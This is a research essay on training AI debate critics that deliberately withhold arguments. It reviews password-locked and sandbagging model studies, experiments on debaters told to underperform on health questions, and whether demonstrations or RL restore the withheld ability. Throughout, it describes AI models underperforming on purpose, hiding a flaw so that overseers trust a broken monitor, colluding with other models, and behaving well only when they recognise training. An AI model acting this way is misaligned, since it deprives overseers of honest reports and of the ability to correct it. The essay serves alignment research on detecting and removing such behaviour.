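Planted flaws can be subtle and still be a poor substitute for natural ones. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small models to notice errors that the researchers had inserted into multiplication and Sudoku working. On multiplication, Google's Gemma 3 recognised 83% of inserted errors but only 20% of those made by an ordinarily fine-tuned copy. The inserted errors were realistic in that the program that produced them, given 10,000 tries per case, exactly reproduced 99% of the sampled natural errors at least once. On Sudoku, another model's recognition rate fell from 94% on inserted errors to 8% on natural ones. These models had around a billion parameters and were correcting their own working, so the drop may be smaller for a capable critic reading someone else's research.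 But the result suggests that realistic errors aren't enough if they appear in the wrong contexts.

*When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) found a similar pattern with critics that look for misquoted table values. A critic trained on one model's real errors on one dataset also did well on other models and tasks. A critic trained on synthetic errors improved more when the model or dataset was familiar, which suggests that it had learnt quirks of the synthetic data.

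Planted flaws can even teach a critic to leave things out. McAleese and colleagues observed that their RL-trained critic had learnt to omit many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. A critic trained only on planted data leaks might expose leaks but overlook a faulty statistical test. Greenblatt's proposal also includes flaws that people already know about, which would add natural errors. These are biased too, since the natural bugs that ChatGPT's reviewers had caught were less severe and easier for people to find than the inserted ones.

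A withholding critic could deliberately report only the flaws that look planted. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell edited code from unedited code and found that small models struggled, while larger ones did better. This result is only partly reassuring, and the test may not measure the right thing, because a classifier can succeed just by finding the bug. A more relevant test would use only flawed code and have the classifier predict whether a person had planted the flaw.

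The planted flaw must also be one the critic would prefer to hide. If the critic can tell that nobody will deploy the monitor, it has no reason to protect the false result and may expose the leak without any training. Brown and colleagues expect SFT on demonstrations to work best when, among other conditions, developers know where the unwanted behaviour occurs well enough to place demonstrations on or near those inputs. A developer who doesn't know what the critic is withholding has to guess, and would do better to plant many kinds of flaw in work that looks consequential.

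### Corrections to the model's own arguments

Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they answer, while the human critiques in McAleese and colleagues' data averaged about 126 tokens. If the trainer demonstrates only the short critique, the critic may learn to answer without reasoning first, and it gets no example of how to find the flaw. Few people could write a convincing version of that reasoning from scratch.

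Greenblatt suggests trajectory edits as a way round this. A person changes a small part of something the model has produced, and the trainer has the model imitate the change. Suppose the critic lists the data files, opens both, and then moves on to the chart. An editor could insert "Sample 17 appears in both files, so I should count the overlap" into its reasoning just before it moves on. Everything after the insertion would then need rewriting. The critic could do this itself, but it might conclude that the overlap is harmless, so the trainer would have to discard continuations that drop the point.

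Editing a model's trace takes less work than writing a full one, though somebody still has to read it closely. It could be particularly useful when the critic does most of the necessary work but stops just short of the damaging conclusion. But the editor needs to notice what is missing, and people correcting a model's text don't often add to it. When McAleese and colleagues gave contractors a draft critique from a model, they commonly kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added new ones. In the earlier summarisation study, people edited only about 15% of the model critiques they used. A critic that withholds an argument leaves a draft with nothing obviously wrong in it. Planting the flaw first would help, since the editor would know which sentence to add.

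A person can also rate parts of a trajectory without rewriting them, for example by marking whether the critic compared the files properly. Greenblatt calls this more granular feedback. Because the ratings serve as rewards rather than demonstrations, they can encourage a useful step only if the critic sometimes takes that step. He leaves open how good human examples must be to force a model to explore, and whether these models reason too differently from humans for edits to work.

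### Arguments from a weaker model

A developer may have an older or smaller model that it trusts not to withhold strong arguments. The developer can sample many critiques from this model, select the best, and train the stronger critic on them. Each example requires only computation and some checking, so the developer can cover far more prompts than if experts wrote the demonstrations.

A weaker model can match a stronger one on arguments that are easy to make but that the stronger one has a reason to avoid. For example, it might immediately report that two files share entries. It would help much less with a flaw that takes insight to find. For those flaws, the trainer can plant one, tell the model about it, and ask it to write the critique, which also saves a person from writing it.

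Debate researchers have already used other debaters' arguments as a first training stage. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4, then trained it further on debates against itself. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points after debate training. The two stages can therefore be combined in practice, but the study didn't test whether this training prevents withholding, and GPT-4 was stronger than the model trained on its transcripts.

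Model-written arguments need checking even when they reach the right conclusion. In the programming part of *FindTheFlaws*, annotators found problems with GPT-4's argument for the correct verdict in 323 of 648 cases. Recchia and colleagues excluded these cases from their main analyses. A trainer who failed to filter out such arguments would teach the critic to make bad arguments for true conclusions, which a capable proposer could refute.

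A stronger critic might also recognise the weaker model's style and learn to imitate it only on prompts like those in the demonstrations. It would then write at the weaker model's level on those prompts and keep withholding strong arguments on others. Whether this happens is an empirical question. Inconclusive early experiments at Redwood Research hint that a few demonstrations of middling quality can make later RL more effective. Developers can also use the trusted model's best samples as a benchmark for the critic.

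### The best argument found by any of several models

The trainer can also run RL on a varied group of capable models and train all of them on the best argument that any one produces. If one model exposes the leak, the others get a demonstration of how to argue it. No person has to be able to write the argument, so this source can supply arguments that the others can't. It also costs more, because the developer has to run and train several frontier models.

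Greenblatt argues that a group would find it hard to keep withholding arguments. All its members would have to avoid the same arguments, so they would need to agree on an exact boundary between what they will and won't say. If one of them crossed the boundary and training made the others follow, they would all need to settle on a new one, and do so reliably every time this happened.

How much a group helps depends on how often its members withhold the same things. Suppose that with probability $c$ every model in the group shares a reason to withhold a given argument, and that otherwise each model withholds it independently with probability $w$. With $k$ models, the chance that nobody makes the argument is at least

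$$c + (1-c)\,w^k.$$

If $c = 0.3$ and $w = 0.5$, a single model withholds the argument with probability 0.65 and a group of five with probability 0.32. Adding more similar models can't bring that probability below 0.3, so the developer gains more by finding models that differ.

As in self-play, five copies of one model would probably all withhold the same arguments. Brown and colleagues warn that even models with different architectures might infer that their goals are similar and collude. A group of different models probably helps most when each is stuck in an arbitrary habit, such as always auditing datasets in the same way, because their habits may well differ and training can then compare them. It helps less if every model recognises that exposing the leak would hurt its aims.

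The method also relies on a judge to pick the best argument. If one model finds a persuasive but false objection, the trainer will pass it on to all the others. With planted flaws, the trainer can avoid this by checking each winning argument against the known answer.

### Reasoning that people cannot read

Developers may build models that do much of their reasoning in activations, internal vectors that pass from one step to the next without becoming text. Greenblatt calls this neuralese and warns that imitation may stop working on models that reason this way. A critic would still address the judge in ordinary language, so a trainer could demonstrate the final critique. But a person can't write an example of the hidden reasoning that leads a critic to compare the files, or edit the step where the critic decides against comparing them.

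He offers several tentative ideas. If the model first learnt its hidden reasoning by predicting human text, the trainer may be able to demonstrate text, then work backwards through the whole computation to adjust all the hidden steps that led to it. Human edits and imitation could then remain useful.

A debater could also be trained to imitate a different model's hidden reasoning. Making it reproduce the other model's activations exactly might badly damage its performance, because the two models may reason in different styles. Greenblatt suggests the looser requirement that a small extra computation be able to predict the other model's activations from the debater's. The imitated model would itself have to be one that doesn't withhold strong arguments.

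People could also rate the critic's visible actions, such as opening the training file, or train it to describe its intermediate conclusions in text. Greenblatt says these descriptions need to look to a human reader like a summary of the hidden reasoning, and to reach conclusions that the reader, with hindsight, judges to be as good as possible. They don't have to translate the reasoning faithfully. A reader who had planted the leak would know that a good summary should mention the overlap. If the critic left it out, the reader could add it and use the corrected summary as a new demonstration.

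## Do demonstrations restore withheld ability in experiments?

Three studies have directly tested whether demonstrations can restore an ability that a model is withholding, though none of them trains debaters. In each study, researchers trained an ordinary language model to underperform on certain tasks or in certain contexts, then tried to undo this. Safety researchers use the term "model organism" for a model they have trained to misbehave so that they can test remedies on it. A "locked model" is a model organism that underperforms but keeps its ability.

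A locked model is a convenient stand-in for a withholding critic because the experimenters know what it can do. They can measure its score in a context where it performs at full strength, then see how much of that score a remedy recovers elsewhere. A developer whose critic never mentions the data leak has no such score to compare against. However, the researchers installed the underperformance themselves, usually with a fairly short run of fine-tuning, so it may be easier to remove than a habit that a model developed on its own.

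### How far a single demonstration went in 2024

Ryan Greenblatt studied this question before he proposed seeding. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, the models performed at full strength. The researchers then tried to recover that performance without the password.

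The locked models had about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The four main tasks were programming, competition mathematics, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge called MMLU, and writing critiques of faulty code. The critique task is the closest to debate. GPT-4 inserted a flaw into each working program and explained it, so every program had a known critique. A critique counted as valid if a text-similarity model rated it close enough in meaning to GPT-4's explanation. The researchers set the cut-off by labelling 50 critiques by hand, and admit that the measure is imperfect.

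On tasks that require long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The researchers tried training on it for 256, 512 and 1,024 passes and reported whichever gave the best average score on the test problems, which slightly inflates the result. Recovery on MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise.

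The critics also improved after very few demonstrations, but they did not return to the level they reached with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues think this is because the full-strength critic had first imitated GPT-4's critiques and then gone through a form of RL, which made it better than imitation alone could. When they used the full-strength critic's own critiques as demonstrations, the locked critic came very close to full strength. A developer whose critic withholds its best critiques wouldn't have those demonstrations, so the more relevant result is the earlier one, in which good reference critiques restored much of the withheld ability but left a large gap.

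Recovery also spread well beyond the demonstrated problems. The researchers trained locked models on 512 demonstrations from a single domain, such as algebra or the easier mathematics problems, and tested them on the others. In mathematics, the models recovered as much as they did when the demonstrations came from every domain. A model locked on both programming and mathematics recovered on both after demonstrations of only one. On MMLU, the spread depended on the subject of the demonstrations. Most of this held with only a few demonstrations, and also when each domain had its own password, although those locks were of poorer quality.

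One would expect this if the shared penalty $d$ accounted for nearly all of the lock and the argument-specific scores $s_i$ for very little. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, offer some evidence that fine-tuned locks work this way. (Sandbagging means deliberate underperformance.) Instead of training eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, they set one component of each model's internal activations to roughly its value during honest performance. This recovered 94% to 101% of the lost accuracy, about the same as fine-tuning. Changing a component identified using grade-school science questions also released withheld knowledge about hazardous subjects. The component behaved like a switch, with accuracy staying low until its value crossed a threshold.

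The switch differed depending on whether prompting, fine-tuning or RL had caused the underperformance. So the wide spread in the 2024 experiments may have occurred because one training run had installed a single switch. A critic that withholds different arguments for different reasons, learned at different points in its training, might not have a single switch.

Greenblatt and colleagues were also worried that locks added by fine-tuning might be unusually shallow. They tested this on tiny transformers that learnt to apply a sequence of simple functions to four numbers. Some models learnt the full task before the lock, as in the main experiments, and others learnt both together from the start. The second group needed two to four times as much data to unlock. They all unlocked eventually, and the amount of data was still small, but the difference is a reason not to read too much into the figure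 of one demonstration.

As a check, the researchers trained locked models on a few answers from the weak model those models already imitated. This should have done nothing, but accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The rise also suggests that some of the recovery comes from disturbing the lock, whatever the demonstrations contain. Good demonstrations raised accuracy much more, so this effect can't explain the main result.

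Another reason for caution is that locking trained each model on the strong behaviour with the password about as much as on the weak behaviour without it. The strong behaviour was therefore well practised, though unlikely in ordinary use. By contrast, a critic able to work out the data leak might never have written that kind of critique, so a few demonstrations might improve it less.

### Locked models that resisted reinforcement learning

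RL did fairly well in the 2024 experiments too. One version ran for 50 rounds, each time sampling 640 answers and training the model on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and critique writing, as long as the model's initial weak behaviour occasionally succeeded. In mathematics, the weakest initial behaviour almost never succeeded, and RL recovered much less. Greenblatt and colleagues warned that a real withholding model might explore even less than theirs did.

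Jang and colleagues built models that explored less than the password-locked models, which had imitated a weaker model and so were sometimes right. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model that reasons in writing before it answers, to follow a strategy for deliberately giving wrong answers whenever a cue in the prompt suggested a safety evaluation.

On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the original model passed about 65% of the test cases. The locked model did as well when the cue was absent but passed only about 20% when it was present. The researchers then applied RL, rewarding correct code. Models with a light lock doubled or tripled their starting scores. Models with a strong lock scored roughly the same as before when the cue was present and kept their high scores when it was absent, so the training hadn't simply damaged them.

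The result was stranger on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where the same RL run made the locked model more accurate without the cue but slightly less accurate with it. The model could use a search tool, and RL rewarded both correct answers and proper use of the tool. With the cue present, the model learnt to search more often.

SFT reversed both locks. For biology, the researchers used 2,560 examples of competent research with the search tool and put the evaluation cue on a random half of them. After 10 training steps, accuracy with the cue present rose from 80% to 98%, matching an unlocked model trained with RL. Performance on a separate virology test returned to the original model's level within 60 steps. Recovery was fast, but the biology lock had left only 18 percentage points to recover.

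The programming test was harder, because the lock had removed more than two thirds of the model's score and the demonstrations came from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The researchers kept only its good solutions. With SFT, the lightly locked model recovered in about 80 steps and the strongly locked one in about 100, both reaching the level they showed without the cue. Whether RL worked at all had depended on the strength of the lock, but the stronger lock added only about 20 steps to SFT. This fits the fact that only the RL gradient shrinks as the withheld behaviour becomes less probable.

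Jang and colleagues call the recovery "encouraging but expected" and give three reasons not to overstate it. First, SFT doesn't depend on which outputs the model produces. Second, the locks came from narrow fine-tuning, which more fine-tuning can readily undo. Third, the models reasoned openly about underperforming before they did it. An example trace that goes straight to solving the problem therefore replaces the step where the locked model decides not to solve it. If a model withholds ability without spelling out the decision, there is no such obvious step to replace.

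Another reason the researchers call the experiment a sense check is that developers often won't have complete examples of good behaviour on the tasks they are worried about. They suggest that future work could use examples from weaker trusted models or from easier tasks. The programming result already partly covers the first of these, since the examples came from a model less than a third of the size. But the good examples still had to be selected, which can be done by running tests for programming and by using inserted flaws for critiques.

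All of these experiments used one family of models and one implementation of GRPO, and none of the locked models had more than 14 billion parameters. A different RL algorithm or a longer run might have broken the strong locks. The researchers also found that tasks with partial credit, such as code that can pass some tests and fail others, were harder for a model to resist than multiple-choice questions.

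### A model that underperformed on only one task

The third study, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), used larger models and addressed a slightly different question. Taylor, Black and colleagues, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute with collaborators at the research organisation FAR.AI and at Anthropic, split into two teams. A red team prepared five models, some of them locked, and a blue team had to work out which ones were underperforming and on what.

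Two of the five models were locked, and both started as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The one code-named Cedar underperformed on many of the tests, while Oak underperformed only on a set of hacking puzzles that the model solves by issuing commands to a computer. The other three models were harmless, though the red team had given some of them odd habits to mislead the investigators.

When the rules allowed training, the blue team trained each model on one example of Claude Opus, a stronger model, solving a problem from the relevant test. As in the 2024 study, the model went over the example many times and the team kept the best checkpoint. This worked on both locked models wherever they had been underperforming, and Cedar then did better than it did with its password. The team ran out of time to try Oak on the hacking puzzles, but in a test after the game, one demonstration raised its score by about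 35 percentage points.

Oak's password raised its score on those puzzles by only 13 points, so most of the improvement can't have come from removing the lock. The demonstration must also have helped the model with the task itself. The harmless models improved as well, one of them by 10 points on graduate-level science questions. Such gains are useful in themselves, but they make it harder to tell whether a model was withholding anything. Even with training allowed, the blue team classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers concentrate for now on removing possible underperformance, because that was easier than detecting it.

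In one test, most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe after seeing one game. The opponent always made the same moves, so a model could win by replaying that game. A critic could do something similar with planted flaws. If every planted leak involves copied samples with changed names, a critic that repeats the demonstrated objection will score very well without becoming any more willing to audit data.

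Demonstrations from another test helped Cedar much more than Oak. A demonstration on a science question raised Cedar's score on the hacking puzzles by 17 points and its score at tic-tac-toe by 41. Demonstrations from other tests had almost no effect on Oak's score on the hacking puzzles. Training Oak on a set of reasoning problems raised its score on those problems by 7 points but did not improve its score on the puzzles it was holding back on. A more general approach, training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, also failed to recover any withheld ability and lowered most scores.

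This result probably differs from the wide spread that Greenblatt and colleagues found because their demonstrations, though from a single domain, always came from one in which the model was underperforming. To imitate them, the model had to stop underperforming. Oak was already trying its best on the reasoning problems, so it could get better at them without changing how it treated the hacking puzzles. In the earlier notation, the penalty $d$ doesn't appear in the logit of an answer that the model is willing to give, so training on that answer doesn't lower $d$.

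A debate trainer's demonstrations should therefore include arguments the critic is withholding. Hundreds of expert critiques of charts and wording would not stop the critic from withholding other arguments, because it already writes critiques of that kind. If Cedar is any guide, the trainer needs to demonstrate some of the withheld arguments, but not all of them.

The study covered only a handful of locked models, and its tests all had clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model which underperforms because of its own goals might adapt to attempts to remove the behaviour, whereas their models had only learnt when to do badly. They also note that for open-ended work, such as research, nobody may be able to write a correct example to train on. Even so, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), which proposes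 a rival method, still describes SFT on a few correct examples as the most widely adopted remedy.

### Why a weaker writer can both help and hurt

GPT-4 and Claude Opus were much better than the models that learnt from them. A developer with a frontier critic would have to rely on demonstrations from people or weaker models, which have produced more mixed results. When Greenblatt and colleagues used demonstrations from Llama-7B, an unremarkable model, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but worse, often much worse, than they could with the password. More demonstrations didn't close the gap. The researchers point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities after fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude, and that such a test could underestimate what the newer model can do. As *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*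 (2026) argues, it makes little sense to say how well SFT works without saying where the demonstrations came from.

A rough calculation shows how imitating a weaker writer can stop a critic from withholding but also limit its performance. Suppose the critic can behave in three ways. At full strength, it finds the decisive flaw in 90% of cases. When it withholds, it mentions the flaw in 20%. It can also write like the weaker model that supplies the demonstrations, which finds the flaw in 60% of cases and misses the point in the rest. Suppose also that SFT favours whichever behaviour makes the demonstrations most likely, which is a simplification but captures the main effect.

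Ten demonstrations from the weaker model will typically include six decisive critiques and four that miss the point. Compared with withholding, they favour full strength by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.2}\right)^6\left(\frac{0.1}{0.8}\right)^4 \approx 2,$$

and they favour writing like the weaker model by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.2}\right)^6\left(\frac{0.4}{0.8}\right)^4 \approx 46.$$

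So the critic stops withholding but learns to imitate a mediocre critic, because the decisive critiques push it away from withholding while the poor ones teach it to miss the point sometimes. If the trainer discards the four poor critiques and keeps the six good ones, the two factors become about 8,300 for full strength and 730 for mediocrity. Full strength then fits the demonstrations better, even though the weaker model wrote all of them.

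Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, found a similar pattern in models that weren't withholding anything. Their strongest evidence comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which solved 60.2% of the problems in a standard mathematics test before further training and 80.2% after RL. They also trained it, without RL, on worked solutions from two weaker models that had learnt to reason through RL.

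| Writer of the solutions | Writer's own score | Student's score after imitating all solutions | Student's score after imitating only correct ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5-billion-parameter model | 32.2% | 52.0% | 69.2% |
| 1.5-billion-parameter model | 59.0% | 71.2% | 79.0% |

Copying all of the smallest writer's solutions made the student worse, but copying only those that reached the right answer made it better. The larger writer was slightly less accurate than the student was before training, yet copying all its solutions improved the student by 11 points, and copying only those with right answers improved it by almost 19. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the student benefits more from well-organised reasoning than from a large or accurate writer. This is hopeful for seeding, since a person or a small trusted model may be able to show a critic how to audit without being the better auditor.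 However, much of the benefit came from filtering for correct answers, which requires someone to know them.

Filtering won't help when the demonstrations are correct but no better than what the student would have written. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) fine-tuned two models on answers from GPT-4.1. The weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gained 14.9 points on a health benchmark and 17.6 on a writing benchmark, while the stronger, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, lost 3.1 and 11.7. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) also found that SFT on another model's reasoning can reduce ability, measured mainly on hard science questions. Taylor and colleagues suggest this may be because reasoning models develop their own styles of thought, which a different model's examples may disrupt.

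If demonstrations restore withheld ability faster than they pass on the writer's weaknesses, a trainer could perhaps stop at the right moment and get a critic that is better than the writer. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this by training locked models on demonstrations of middling quality and checking whether accuracy rose above its final level during training. It did so in only one case, in mathematics with Llama-7B as the writer, and not by much. They call such overshooting "weak and rare", so a trainer can't count on it.

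The researchers also tested a less cooperative model. Besides its weak and full-strength behaviours, it had already been taught a third, at about the level of the middling writer. When it was then given the middling demonstrations, it matched the writer's accuracy faster and overshot it by even less. This is some evidence for the worry that a strong critic could recognise a weaker model's work and switch to writing at that level. This model was taught the intermediate behaviour in advance, but a capable model that can imitate many styles might not need this training.

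### What reinforcement learning adds afterwards

A critic at the weaker writer's level is much more useful to an RL trainer than to a judge. SFT copies the points that miss as well as those that succeed, whereas RL can reinforce only the decisive critiques. In the example above, a critic that finds the flaw 60% of the time gives RL plenty of successes and failures to compare, which is about the best starting point for training.

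Greenblatt and colleagues tested demonstrations and RL together on models locked at the level of a one-billion-parameter model. They first trained the models on a few demonstrations from a seven-billion-parameter model of the same family, then applied RL. The short round of imitation helped a lot, and RL often reached high accuracy in fewer steps than it did alone. This result supports using middling demonstrations more strongly than the overshoot test does, because it shows that they can prepare a model for RL to raise it past the demonstrator's level, even if they may not do so themselves.

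The best point to stop SFT came earlier than accuracy on held-out problems would suggest. A model trained for longer on a few examples scores higher before RL but learns less during it, probably because it imitates the writer more closely and tries fewer approaches of its own. For a debater, this suggests judging the SFT stage by how many different good arguments appear in its samples, rather than by how many debates the critic wins when SFT ends.

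These experiments rewarded models only for correct answers. A debate judge is less reliable than a check for correctness, so it matters whether imitation also prepares a model for RL with poor feedback. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested small models with few training problems, with noisy rewards, and with rewards based on stand-ins for correctness, such as a majority vote. A three-billion-parameter Llama model learnt more if it had first imitated worked reasoning, and it needed this step to learn substantially. The gains were modest without additional pretraining, but with both, the model learnt in conditions where it had previously collapsed. The model wasn't withholding anything, so the result concerns ordinary inability, but a seeded critic trained with a fallible judge would face the same kind of feedback.

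RL can also repair some of the damage from imitation. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) concludes that RL after SFT mostly restores general abilities that heavy SFT had weakened, and adds little that is fundamentally new. If that is right, RL still suits this purpose, because the developer of a withholding critic wants to recover an ability the model already has, and needs RL mainly to reverse the drop in quality caused by imitation. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, the RL method improved both the stronger and the weaker model, whereas imitating GPT-4.1 had made the stronger one worse.

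RL still depends on what the model tries. These experiments did not measure whether success with some withheld arguments would lead the model to make others, which is the assumption behind the exploration cascade.

### If the model can tell training apart

The studies so far assume that a model which learns to do well in training will do well afterwards. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model might instead perform properly only where it recognises training and keep underperforming elsewhere. They mention easily verified answers and text that the model didn't write as possible signs of training. Training on planted flaws has the first feature by design and is likely to have the second.

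They argue this but did not build a model to test it. But the biology experiment by Jang and colleagues shows that one training run can teach a model different things in different contexts. During the same RL, their locked model got better at answering questions without the evaluation cue and worse at answering questions with it. The cue was a short tag at the start of the prompt. A debater might find a subtler one, for example that the projects in practice debates are always small and tidy, or that everything in them was created recently.

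When the same researchers removed the lock with SFT, they put the tag on a random half of the demonstrations, so the examples gave the model no basis for treating tagged prompts differently. This worked because the researchers knew what the tag was. A developer who doesn't know what a critic is looking for has to make the training debates resemble real ones in every respect the critic might notice, which is much harder.

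Some of the 2024 results are more comforting. Even when each domain had its own password, which made the domains easy to tell apart, unlocking one still tended to unlock the others. But those models had nothing to gain by treating the domains differently. A critic whose goal is to have developers trust a broken monitor has an incentive to learn the narrowest lesson that fits its training, such as "expose leaks in practice debates". We can't tell from the three studies how much difference such an incentive makes, because none of their locked models had one beyond what the researchers trained in directly.

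A trainer can at least remove some of the clues that would let the critic work out that it is being taught. The trainer could plant the leak in a copy of a current monitor project, keeping the original scripts, logs and half-finished notes, and run the debate with the same prompts and judge as the debates the company relies on. Projects with no planted flaw should go through the same process, so that the critic can't infer from the setting that there is a flaw to find. Each of these steps takes more work than writing a batch of toy examples.

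## What is different when the withholding happens inside a debate?

The locked models in those studies worked alone, and their trainers could usually check whether an answer was right. In a debate, a model's reward depends on a judge who can be fooled, and its opponent may have the same reasons to withhold arguments. In September 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues published two experiments on withholding in debate. RL was slow to remove the withholding in both, but for different reasons, and both reasons matter to a developer planning to use demonstrations.

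### A critic that accepts false health claims

The first experiment reduced a debate to a single exchange. A fixed proposer answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, lying on a random half of them. The critic, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained with RL, said whether it agreed with each answer.

Before RL, the researchers locked the critic on health questions by instructing the model to be uncritical of health claims, collecting what it wrote, and fine-tuning it on those texts without the instruction. The locked critic caught 8% of the lies about health, compared with 56% for the original model. The model could answer all of these questions correctly when asked directly, so even the original version accepted many answers that it could have recognised as false.

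A simple rule stood in for the judge, which let the researchers control how often it made mistakes. The critic earned 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, with one exception. When it accepted a lie about health, a judge of strength $c$ gave it 0 with probability $c$ and 1 otherwise. Accepting the lie was therefore worth $1-c$ on average, while exposing it was always worth 1. If $p$ is the probability that the critic exposes a lie, the earlier formula for a seeded argument gives an expected gradient of

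$$p(1-p)\,c.$$

With $p = 0.08$, this is about 0.074 for a perfect judge and 0.0074 for the weakest judge in the experiment ($c = 0.1$). The critic always does best by exposing the lie, but RL gets only a tenth as much learning signal from the weak judge.

Recovery was slow even with the perfect judge. After 6,380 training steps the locked critic was still improving, and its last three scores were about 58%, 64% and 74%. A control model without the lock had levelled off near 90% much earlier. Those scores come from only about 54 questions, so each could easily be off by 10 points. The gap between the locked critic and the control grew steadily as the judge got weaker.

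Lack of exploration probably doesn't explain all of this. If the critic exposed lies at the same 8% rate on every question, it would expose a given lie at least once in 16 attempts about 74% of the time. But 8% is an average, and there could be many questions on which the critic almost never objects. To give RL the best chance of removing the lock, Brown and colleagues also used a variant of GRPO that still learns from groups in which every attempt fails.

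Nobody tried seeding the locked critic with a warm start on health demonstrations, but the control gives a rough idea of what that might achieve. The control began RL at 56%, and the locked critic might improve about as quickly if the warm start brought it back to that level. Fine-tuning created the lock, so more fine-tuning could probably undo it, as it did for the locked models of Jang and colleagues.

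The researchers also used two language models as judges. Both did slightly worse than a rule-based judge that caught the same share of the critic's errors. This may be because a language model keeps making the same mistakes on the same questions, which leaves the critic a stable set of lies it can safely accept, though the researchers didn't test this. In ongoing follow-up work, a judge that never penalised a fixed set of inputs also delayed recovery. The critic earns the same reward on those inputs whether it speaks up or stays quiet, so RL would neither reinforce a seeded argument nor remove it.

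### Debaters told to underperform on health

The second experiment used full debates between copies of one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The researchers first fine-tuned it to give wrong answers, with convincing reasoning, on every topic. During RL, the researchers prompted both debaters to underperform on health questions by always answering "A", and to answer everything else normally. In some prompts they gave this as a plain instruction, and in others they asked the model to act as a covertly misaligned AI. The proposer and critic each stated an answer and could change it during the debate. About 18 of the 128 debates at each training step (14%) were on health questions.

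Accuracy on the other topics climbed back towards the original model's level, so the RL itself worked. Health accuracy recovered much more slowly. Longer debates slowed its recovery further, and slightly slowed recovery on the other topics.

The debaters agreed with each other less often on health than on other topics, which suggests that this was not successful collusion, even though every extra turn gave them another chance to settle on the wrong answer together. Their arguments also often revealed why they had chosen a wrong answer, and the judge penalised them for it. Answering "A" on health questions went with heavier penalties than giving other wrong answers, and the debaters followed the instruction less and less as training went on. The choice of judge made little difference, though it had mattered a lot in the first experiment.

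Delayed reward could be another explanation. The judge gives its verdict only at the end, so in a long debate it is harder for RL to credit the statement that won the debate. Brown and colleagues think this may account for the small slowdown on other topics, but probably not for the much larger one on health.

### Generalisation splitting

The researchers found the main cause by changing the share of health questions in training. They ran the experiment with the usual 14%, with half, and with none, and repeated all three without the instruction to underperform.

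Without the instruction, the debaters recovered quickly on every topic, whatever share of their training questions were about health. Even those that never saw a health question in training recovered almost completely on health. With the instruction, recovery on health depended heavily on that share. Health accuracy barely rose with no health questions in training, and it lagged far behind at 14%. At 50%, accuracy recovered at the same rate on both sets of questions, even though the debaters were still instructed to fail on one of them.

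If the debaters had been skilfully resisting training on health, raising the share of health questions shouldn't have brought the two rates together. Brown and colleagues conclude that the instruction had caused generalisation splitting, so that improvement no longer carried over between health and the other topics. Performance on health then had to recover through the health debates alone. There were roughly 4,600 of these over the whole run when health made up 14% of the training, compared with 16,400 at 50%.

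Their explanation is that on a health question the model begins by reasoning about how to underperform, and everything it writes afterwards follows from that reasoning. On other topics, it has never practised answering correctly after such a start. When the researchers had the debaters write a haiku before answering health questions normally, improvement still carried over, so an unusual opening isn't enough to cause the split. They suspect the split occurs only when the answer depends in some way on the reasoning before it.

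The nearest known precedent is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, in which a behaviour tied to a trigger survived safety training on prompts without the trigger. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) reports a more extreme case. RL raised accuracy on one set of prompts while accuracy on a second set with the same underlying questions fell to 0%. The paper attributes this to training selecting one of several conditional behaviours the model already had, rather than to a loss of ability.

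The runs without health questions may have a simpler explanation: the debaters got better at health questions but kept obeying the instruction on them, since nothing in that training penalised them for it. Brown and colleagues leave a version of this open, because they didn't check whether removing the instruction after training would make health accuracy jump. A jump would mean that the improvement had carried over and the instruction was masking it. The simpler explanation fits the run at 50% less well. In that run the other topics recovered more slowly than usual, as one would expect if they too had lost the benefit of training elsewhere.

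### Demonstrations on the wrong topic

These runs used RL, so applying them to seeding is an inference, but they suggest that demonstrations on other topics may not carry over to the topic on which a debater withholds. For example, a critic could learn from demonstrations to expose faulty statistics and mislabelled charts, and still begin every debate about a safety monitor by considering how to protect the monitor.

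The studies of locked models already gave one reason to expect this. Demonstrations on tasks where the model called Oak was doing its best did not improve its performance on the task where it was underperforming. The debate experiment suggests a further problem, because its debaters began by answering wrongly on every topic. Training them to stop answering wrongly on topics other than health corrected a real failure on those topics, and without the instruction, that correction spread to health. In the earlier notation, lowering a shared penalty $d$ isn't enough if health arguments have a second penalty that training on other topics doesn't lower.

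This needn't make seeding impractical, since very few demonstrations were sometimes enough to overcome a fine-tuned lock. A thousand demonstrations spread evenly over 50 topics would give 20 per topic, which might be enough. The more serious risk is that the developer leaves out the one topic that matters.

If the explanation of splitting is right, that is another reason to include reasoning in the demonstrations. An example in which the critic opens the training file and starts counting duplicates shows the critic how to begin without first thinking about what to hide.

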